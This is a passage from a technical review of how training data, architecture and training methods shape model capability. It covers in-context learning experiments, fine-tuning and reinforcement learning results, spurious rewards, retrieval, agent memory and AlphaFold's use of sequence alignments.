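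Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't have models for every combination of corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and they didn't test LSTMs. Some published models also didn't fit the expected curve, possibly because they use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, a design choice called weight tying. Following the curve doesn't guarantee ability either, since Mamba never beat chance on the harder part of ARC although its loss there followed the power law.

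### Equal loss and unequal abilities

Accuracy is less predictable than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment sometimes altered the trend completely.

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest exception to the rule that models with equal loss have equal ability. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many of these models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them used for each token.

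Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss. Scores on trivia questions and sentence completion also improved, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose and then fell. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the scores, but neither removed the pattern. Programming scores showed a similar decline when models had many experts and used few at a time.

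Some of this depends on how architecture interacts with the amount of data. When the corpus is fixed, adding experts leaves fewer tokens per parameter. Mathematical accuracy peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, while recall of facts kept improving with more parameters. Nakamura and colleagues note that a larger corpus could shift the best design toward more experts, even for reasoning. A developer therefore needs to know how much text is available before choosing the number of experts.

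Other studies also find that the mixture-of-experts design helps recall more than reasoning, but they differ on how models with equal loss compare. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), mixture-of-experts models recalled facts better than ordinary transformers with the same perplexity, and were about as good at reasoning. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that loss predicted scores on most tasks regardless of the share of parameters a model used per token. On some tasks, though, models that used a smaller share did worse at the same loss. The paper suggests that these models may do too little computation per token when they answer.

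The benchmarks in *LLMs on the Line* are also mostly short questions, which don't test the main weakness of a fixed-size state. The phone-book experiment by Jelassi and colleagues showed that this weakness may not appear in the loss. The evidence that architecture has little effect at equal loss is therefore strong for ordinary short questions, but much weaker for long inputs or multi-step reasoning.

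### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some abilities may need both the right data and the right architecture. One possible example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. It became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's large transformer, but it was unclear whether the transformer or the training text was responsible. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested both explanations on a small artificial task.

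The experiments used Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight images with their labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could answer correctly by memorizing the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the first eight images, so the model could find the answer in the context instead. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not just choose the most common label.

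To test for in-context learning, the researchers showed the model two characters it had never seen, with four examples of each, and randomly labeled one 0 and the other 1. Guessing would be right half the time. A separate test used familiar characters that didn't appear among the examples, so the model had to use what it had learned in training.

Transformers learned from the context only when the training data had both bursty sequences and many different characters. This ability improved when the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotating and flipping the characters raised it to 12,800. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, and when the drawings of each character varied more.

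Most of these changes made memorization worse. The two abilities coexisted when the frequency of the k-th most common character was proportional to 1/k, which is roughly how word frequencies are distributed in natural languages. Models then memorized the common characters and learned the others from context.

Chan and colleagues matched ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs to the transformer in depth, number of parameters and hidden layer size, and searched over many training settings. With 1,600 classes and 90 percent bursty sequences, none of the recurrent models performed above chance on the in-context test.

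If changing only the data or only the architecture doesn't improve performance, the entire improvement from changing both is a joint effect. An additive formula can still fit the results fairly well. For example, if three of the four combinations score 50 percent and the fourth scores 90, the formula explains two thirds of the variance.

Later experiments weakened the conclusion about architecture. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested thirteen architectures on the same task in 1,512 training runs. In their best runs, all three types of recurrent network learned from context when at least 90 percent of the sequences were bursty, and one type did so at 50 percent. On average, though, the recurrent networks failed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky training settings.

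Architecture therefore seems to affect how readily in-context learning appears, not whether it is possible. Differences among transformers support this. Llama 2's design strongly favored in-context learning when 50 percent of sequences were bursty, while GPT-2's needed 90 percent, possibly because the two encode position differently. The data requirement was more consistent across architectures, since none learned from context without bursty sequences.

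Lee and colleagues also trained the architectures on short children's stories. An LSTM and a convolutional network reached similar loss, but more context improved one's predictions considerably more than the other's, so equal loss doesn't always mean equal use of context. Tong and Pehlevan (2024) found in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* that, on other artificial tasks, even multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention or recurrence, learned from context about as well as transformers with the same compute. They leave open whether this holds for large models on real tasks.

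In theory, any good language model should show some in-context learning. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the training loss as a sum over positions in the text. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, the best possible loss at each position is no higher than at the one before, because more context can't make an ideal prediction worse. A model that comes close to the minimum loss must therefore use its context, whatever its architecture.

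The data determines how much a model can gain from seeing earlier symbols. Earlier tosses of a biased coin don't help a model that already knows the bias. In a sequence where a 1 can never follow another 1, a model gets all the available benefit from seeing the previous symbol. The theorem applies to text like the training data and doesn't establish that a model can learn unfamiliar tasks. It also assumes that the model gets close to the minimum, which a fixed-size state may prevent.

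*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) confirms that burstier sequences improve in-context learning, but in its experiments they only slowed memorization early in training and didn't reduce it in the end. For language models, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) replaces burstiness with two measurable quantities: how often a token recurs within the context, and how reliably the same token follows it each time. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

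With a context of only 32 tokens, these heads formed weakly or not at all. Longer contexts contain more repetitions, even when the corpus stays the same. Context length is part of the model recipe, but it also determines which patterns in the data are available to the model during training.

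## Post-training data: demonstrations, distillation and reinforcement learning

Training on fewer than a thousand worked solutions raised one language model's score on a mathematics competition from 17 percent to 57 percent, with no change to its architecture. The same solutions helped much less with an earlier model of the same size and architecture whose pretraining covered mathematics less well. Reinforcement learning depends on the base model in a similar way, so some of the gain that appears during post-training comes from pretraining data.

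### How each kind of data changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, a form of training by imitation, each example consists of a task and an expert's answer. Training minimizes the same loss as pretraining, but only over the expert's tokens, so each update makes the expert's next step more probable. If the task involves tools such as web search, the answer is a sequence of thoughts, actions and results. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) explains that the developer collects the tool results in advance and includes them in the context, so the model learns to produce only the thoughts and actions.

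In distillation, the expert is another model, called the teacher. In the classic form, the student learns the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, the loss at each position is −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. The student therefore learns which alternatives were nearly as good, which it couldn't learn from a single correct token. This form requires the teacher's probabilities and is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. Most recent reasoning datasets contain only the teacher's text, so training on them is identical to imitation, and anyone who can query the teacher can collect the data.

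In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the data item is a question and a verifier, which is a program that checks answers. No worked solution is necessary. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model generates several answers, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. A popular method called GRPO weights the update for answer i by

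A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where the mean and standard deviation are over all answers to the same question. If every answer fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once. A model that solves it 1 percent of the time has only a 15 percent chance of doing so. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds already.

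### Small sets and large recipes

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each, and kept 1,000. It chose most of these because they covered many subjects and were too hard for two existing models. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions and took the best solutions from people and several reasoning models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find a good recipe for distillation, then used it to produce 1.2 million examples. A successor project, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026), did the same for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer.

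All four teams fine-tuned models from Qwen, a family developed by the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Study | Base model | Examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 |
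| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | Seven agent benchmarks | 22.8 | 44.8 |

The first two rows give different starting scores for the same model on the same 30 problems. Muennighoff and colleagues had the model answer each problem once, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 randomized attempts. Part of the difference between their gains may therefore come from how they tested the model.

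Training on the 1,000 examples took 7 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5 takes over 100,000 times as much compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to write and filter the solutions.

The choice of examples made a large difference. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 50.0 on AIME 2024 when trained on the selected questions, but 36.7 when trained on 1,000 random ones. Training on all 59,000 took 56 times as long and gave 53.3, which is within the margin of error of the selected set's score. When Ye and colleagues trained on the same 500 problems with solutions of different quality, the best solutions gave scores about 15 points higher than the worst. Using harder problems raised the score by 16 points.

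In the larger recipe comparison, Guha and colleagues changed one step of the pipeline in each experiment and trained on 31,600 examples each time. The source of the questions had the clearest effect. The average score was 17.2 points higher with the best source of programming questions than with the worst, and 5 points higher with the two best sources than with a mix of sixteen. Selecting difficult questions also helped, but removing answers that seemed wrong did not.

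A better model isn't necessarily a better teacher. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, taught mathematics and programming better than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored 23 points higher on one of the science tests. When Raoof and colleagues trained agents, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model of the five they tried as teachers, but its students averaged 11.9 on three benchmarks, while those of the open model GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2. OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning, which may leave less for a student to imitate, but this can't explain the result for R1, whose reasoning is public.

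A lack of variety limited the gains from the agent data. Generating more solutions to the same tasks stopped raising scores between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. Raoof and colleagues then took one source with 997 tasks and had a model rewrite them into more than 21,000 versions. Scores kept rising, even though the rewrites introduced no new underlying problems. The team used only Qwen3 models, so the experiments don't show how much of the final score came from Qwen3's pretraining.

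### Whether a thousand examples create reasoning

In the small-set studies, neither group claims that its examples created the ability to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already supplied it and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed depends mainly on how complete the model's knowledge is, not on how hard the task is.

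An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions in the s1 training set correct, so the model can't have gained mainly by learning correct mathematics from them. It more likely learned to work at length and check its steps, using mathematics it already knew.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the Qwen2.5 model, but Alibaba pretrained it on weaker data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1 and 94.8. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, though the two models had also received different post-training. These are final scores, so some of the gap existed before this fine-tuning.

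Small datasets also work less well on small models. Bespoke Labs, a data company, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 17,000 distilled examples. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3 on AIME 2024, up from the original model's 26.7, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.3, no better than the original's 15.0. Later 7-billion-parameter models reached 29.3 with 114,000 examples and 69.0 with 1.2 million, although the recipe also improved.

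This makes it hard to believe that post-training only ever activates skills a model already has. If it did, a short demonstration should be enough, and a million examples should add little. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that the original model did worse than the fine-tuned one even when they sampled 64 answers from it and took the most common. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a thousand examples can teach a strong model to combine skills it already has, while weaker models need much more data and probably learn new skills from it.

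### The same reinforcement learning on different base models

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen improved substantially on mathematics tests, while Llama barely improved and got worse on one of them. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached its output limit.

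The team tried to improve Llama with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more selective text. In tests with 20 billion tokens each, one corpus of mathematical web pages led to large gains from reinforcement learning, while another led to only marginal gains. The team then trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens of high-quality text and another 20 billion that emphasized worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

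Llama's architecture stayed the same throughout, so it was not the obstacle. But the intervention was large, since training a 3-billion-parameter model on 220 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, hundreds of times the compute used for the 1,000-example fine-tuning.

Some of the benefit didn't show up in standard tests of the base model and appeared only after reinforcement learning. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found the same thing in a cleaner experiment. They applied the same reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in training, so the architecture and size were identical, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Two copies scored 3.5 percent before reinforcement learning, but their best runs ended at 8.5 and 55 percent.

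A copy from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained only 0.4 points on average. One from the end, after 3.9 trillion tokens, rose from 2.5 percent to an average of 82 percent. The copies had seen different amounts of text as well as different content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But it shows that a benchmark score can fail to reflect most of what pretraining has contributed.

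### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the verifier with worse and worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 49.4 percent on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
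| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin toss, gave the model no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But for OLMo 2 7B, only correct rewards gave a significant gain. Random rewards generally did little for Llama models or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while it reasons, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65 percent of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterwards. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without it. In the revised version of the paper, they attribute the change to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only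 to 0.12. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the rule doesn't restrict its increase. Random updates may therefore strengthen behaviors that are already common.

But the switch to code can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65 to 90 percent would have added about 8 points. Even raising it to 100 percent would have added 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4 observed.

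Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 and attributed them to contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also gained from incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo didn't, and interpreted this as a sign of memorized problems.

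The starting score may also be too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so some of the apparent improvement from training may only be a recovery of that lost accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the Shao study among several whose reported gains may depend on understated baselines.

Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports them in models outside the Qwen family. The paper argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and suggests that a strong model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training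 checkpoint gained 13.7 points with one set of answers and 4.5 with another, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9 and 0.6. The quality of the answers therefore can't explain the difference between the checkpoints.

The problems were newly generated, so memorized test questions are unlikely to have caused the effect. But the effect is too erratic for random rewards to be a useful training method. Of twelve copies from mid-training, only three gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards, and one lost 11.8.

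The quality of reinforcement learning data also matters. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that supposedly all-wrong answer keys in earlier work contained many correct answers. With keys that were really wrong, models did 8 to 10 percent worse on mathematics than with clean ones. Removing wrong answers didn't help in distillation, where a worked solution with a wrong ending still contains many useful steps. In reinforcement learning, the data only add a judgment of whether the model's own attempt is right.

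These studies show that pretraining and mid-training data largely determined what short reinforcement learning runs could achieve. They don't show that reinforcement learning never teaches anything new. Shao and colleagues suggest this only for the compute budgets of open projects. Their main runs lasted 300 steps, and the leading companies train for much longer.

### Crediting the method or the data

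Reinforcement learning tasks, including their verifiers, and the method that trains on them are each of little use without the other. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from combining them, and any division of credit between them is a convention. In an extreme case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so the algorithm generated nearly all of its own data.

The inseparability extends to the stages of post-training. Raoof and colleagues give average scores on three agent benchmarks for Qwen3-8B with and without each stage:

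| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Demonstrations | 15.1 | 21.7 |

Reinforcement learning is worth 0.9 points or 6.6, depending on whether the model has first learned from demonstrations.

The tasks used in reinforcement learning are also useful without it, because a developer can have a teacher model solve the same questions and train a student model on the solutions. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with no reinforcement learning, and it averaged slightly higher than comparable models trained with reinforcement learning. Their teacher had been through reinforcement learning, so the method still contributed indirectly.

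A developer can ask how much it would gain by improving one part now, even where dividing credit for the total is arbitrary. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of tasks using the same training method. Average scores ranged from 14.1 to 21.7, while repeated runs varied by about 2 points. Zhu and Kang varied the method instead and found that, when trained on wrong answer keys, several improved algorithms did about as well as basic GRPO. In these experiments, a developer with a working method had more to gain from better data than from a better algorithm. That may not hold for long training runs, where stability matters more.

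Data is also more expensive and harder to obtain than methods. Once someone publishes a method, others can copy it at almost no cost. DeepSeek described GRPO in 2024, and by 2025 academic teams were using it routinely. Tasks and expert demonstrations, however, have to be created for each field, and companies rarely share them. Raoof and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on its V4 model has more than 50 pages on architecture and training but only two paragraphs on the training data.

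Spending gives some idea of how much companies value this data. Ho writes in a 2026 newsletter article for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a website or a software project with tests. Surge AI, which supplies data from human experts, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

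These figures reflect what companies expect to gain from data, not how much of their models' progress came from it. A cheap dataset, such as 817 well-chosen solutions, may add more than a costly one. Ho also notes that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture improvements in post-training, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

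## Data supplied at deployment: prompts, retrieval and memory

Giving Llama 2 7B text retrieved from a store of 1.4 trillion tokens raised its score on trivia questions from 64.1 to 77.0 without changing its weights. The same store added only 3.5 points on MMLU. Most other experiments with deployment-time data also suggest that new text supplies missing facts more readily than missing skills.

### How fixed weights use new information

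The simplest way to give a finished model new information is to put solved examples in the prompt. In an illustration from *Agentic Large Language Models*, the user lists three English words with their French translations, then writes "cheese", and the model should continue with "fromage". *Structured Prompting* (2022) gives the general form. If Z is the text of all the examples joined together and x is the new input, the model's answer is

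ŷ = the y that maximizes P(y | Z, x)

The weights determine P, and the user changes only Z. Whether a model can learn from Z at all depends partly on its training data, as the experiments with handwritten characters showed.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the choice of text for the prompt. The developer builds an index by cutting documents into passages and using a small network to turn each passage into a vector. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector, and a search finds the passages with the most similar vectors. The program inserts these passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

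Stored memory usually works the same way, except that the passages come from the model's own earlier work or conversations. Tool results, such as the output of a calculator or a web search, also enter the context as text.

### Examples in the prompt

Davidson and colleagues used published GPT-3 results to estimate how much solved examples in the prompt improve performance. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the version with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples than the version with 175 billion did without them, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26. On a test of physical reasoning and another of conversational question answering, the smaller version with examples beat only the 13-billion-parameter version without them, a gain of about 2. Some of the SuperGLUE gain may come from the examples showing the required answer format, which a larger model without examples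 has to infer.

Early transformers typically had room for 2,048 tokens, or between 5 and 100 examples. Longer contexts now hold thousands of examples. In 2024 Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues found that accuracy on classification tasks with many labels kept rising as they added examples, and sometimes matched fine-tuning. But the model did almost as well when it could process the examples only in small separate groups. Most of the gain therefore came from finding similar examples to copy from rather than learning the task better.

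In the same year, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. In 2025 Aycock and colleagues tested the grammar book's explanations and its translated sentences separately, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the sentences in the models they tested.

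### Test-time training

A system can also use the examples in a prompt to update a temporary copy of the weights before it answers. Under the definitions used here, those examples are training data, even though they arrive after the model's release. Gupta and colleagues define inference as a stage in which the weights don't change, so this update would count as training under their definition too.

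Updating a model's weights can make the same data more useful. In 2024 Akyürek and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten examples of each task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. With the examples only in the prompt, the model scored 50.5 percent. When they also trained the model briefly on the same examples, it scored 57.8 percent.

### Retrieval from a trillion-token store

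Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, ran the largest open test of retrieval at the time. Their store, MassiveDS, was about 83 percent general web text, with the rest drawn from books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and other sources. For each question, a retriever with 177 million parameters chose three passages of 256 words, and the program put the best match closest to the question. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

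| Task | No retrieval | 2018 Wikipedia only | Full store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |

On Natural Questions, adding the other 1.4 trillion tokens to Wikipedia did not improve results, because the annotators took the answers from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The full store matched or nearly matched the best single source on all four tasks, which is useful because developers seldom know in advance which source holds the answers.

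On factual questions, retrieval could make up for a model's smaller size. Retrieving from a store of fewer than 100 billion tokens, Llama 2 7B beat Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B, neither of which used retrieval, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On MMLU and MedQA, retrieval never made a smaller model outperform a larger one.

How the model was trained also mattered. Shao and colleagues compared Pythia models, trained on up to 300 billion tokens, with early OLMo models, most of which had trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of better text. On the factual tasks, the two families improved along similar curves. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia stayed close to chance even with 12 billion parameters and the full store, while OLMo gained from retrieval. Models seem to learn early in training to copy an answer out of a passage, and only later to reason with its contents. The two families differ in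 more than their data, though, so this comparison can't show that better pretraining text caused OLMo's gains.

Poor search also limited the gains. When the researchers retrieved 500 passages and used a slower, more accurate network to choose the best three, scores on the factual tasks rose. They rose much further when the program chose passages by comparing them with the correct answer. The store therefore often held a useful passage that the retriever had ranked too low. For MMLU and MedQA, the store may have lacked the right documents, since it contained few textbooks and little medical literature, so weak reasoning may not be the only reason for the small gains on those tests.

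### Training a model to use documents

A model can also learn to make better use of the passages it receives. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions that came with several documents, most of them irrelevant. The target answers contained quotations from the relevant document and reasoning based on it. Some training examples omitted the relevant document, so the model had to memorize part of the material.

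The loss is the ordinary one for imitation, except that the model also sees the documents, C:

loss = −Σ log P(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x, C)

Here x is the question and y_t is the t-th token of the target answer. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) applies the method to this exam and takes C from the same search system that the finished model will use, so training exposes the model to the kinds of mistakes that system makes.

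Zhang and colleagues compared the result with GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one document, PubMedQA covers biomedical research, and the other three tests ask for working calls to software libraries:

| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with documents | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
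| Llama 2 7B with documents | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned without documents | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| The same model, tested with documents | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5 on four of the five tests. Gupta and colleagues cite this as evidence that the right data can matter more than size. That is fair, but much of that data is training data. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, fine-tuning without any documents came within 0.3 points of RAFT. GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on these tasks, so it was at a disadvantage on tests that require a particular form of answer. The original Llama model scored almost zero on HotpotQA largely because its answers were in the wrong style. GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning in the training answers, so RAFT also includes some distillation.

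The fourth row shows that documents can harm performance. A model that had learned to answer from memory lost 18 points on Hugging Face and 26 on TensorFlow Hub when it also received documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to extract useful information from its context.

### Agent memory and long contexts

Memory can also store methods, as in two agents from 2023 that Davidson and colleagues describe. Reflexion had GPT-4 review what went wrong in an attempt, then added the review to the prompt for the next attempt. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, saved programs that worked and combined them into longer ones.

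In 2025 Suzgun and colleagues tested a memory called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model keeps notes on useful solutions as it works through a series of problems. GPT-4o's success rate at the Game of 24, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, rose from about 10 percent to 99 percent. The model had written a short program to try the combinations and reused it on later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its score on AIME math problems.

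This is the best evidence that deployment-time data can supply something like a skill. But the puzzles were nearly identical in structure, and the model had to be able to write the program in the first place. Smaller models benefited much less, probably because they produced fewer solutions worth saving.

Choosing what to put in the context matters even when everything fits. In 2025 the company Chroma tested recent models on questions about long chat histories. The models did better when given only the few hundred relevant tokens than when given the whole history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it has an interest in this result, but it published its code.

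### Protein structure: related sequences as input

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting those shapes. The system takes as input a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. A program searches large databases for these related sequences each time a user requests a prediction, so the alignment is data supplied at deployment.

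Alignments are informative because evolution tends to preserve structure. The main clue, described in *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025), is that when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other. Positions that change together across many relatives are therefore probably close together in space.

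Withholding the alignment makes AlphaFold 2 much less accurate. With it, AlphaFold 2 averages about 0.85 on CASP14, a set of blind test proteins from 2020. This is a TM-score, which measures how well the overall shape matches on a scale from 0 to 1. *Improved Protein Structure Prediction Using a New Multi‐Scale Network and Homologous Templates* reports an average of only 0.34 on CASP14 domains when AlphaFold 2 receives a single sequence. The two averages cover slightly different sets of targets, but that can't explain such a large drop.

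A modest number of related sequences is usually enough for an accurate prediction. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences. *Rapidly evolving aphid gall effector proteins exhibit saposin-like folds* randomly thinned the alignments of 100 insect proteins and found that accuracy leveled off at about 16 relatives. Thinning changes only the alignment, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation across different proteins, some of which are easier to predict for other reasons.

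The loss of the alignment's information explains only part of the drop from 0.85 to 0.34. *RaptorX-Single* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested several systems on 67 antibodies. Without alignments, AlphaFold 2's average error in the stable framework of the heavy chain rose from 0.48 to 10.84 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). ESMFold, which never uses alignments, had an error of only 0.51. One sequence was therefore enough to predict this region well, and AlphaFold 2 failed mainly because it had trained on alignments and had not learned to work without them.

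A fairer way to value the alignment is to compare AlphaFold 2 with models that developers built to do without one. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, report these average TM-scores:

| Model | Input | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | One sequence | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | One sequence | 0.837 | 0.720 |

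The gap is small on ordinary proteins but substantial on hard ones. SimpleFold also replaces most of AlphaFold 2's specialized architecture with standard transformer blocks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the alignment.

These models still depend on evolutionary data, because they read the sequence with a protein language model pretrained on millions or billions of natural sequences. *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) describes this as shifting the computational burden from the search at the time of use to pretraining. SimpleFold also trained on about 9 million predicted structures, some of which AlphaFold 2 had produced from alignments. For similar reasons, *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022) questions whether such models really work from a single sequence, and points out that they do much worse on proteins with few known relatives. AlphaFold 2 has the same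 weakness, and Jing and colleagues found that their single-sequence model outperformed it on 11 proteins with no known relatives.

More specialized training data can also replace an alignment. Fine-tuning the RaptorX model on about 5,000 antibody chains reduced its error in the most variable loop of the heavy chain from 4.33 to 2.65 ångströms. AlphaFold 2, which used alignments, had an error of 3.55 ångströms.

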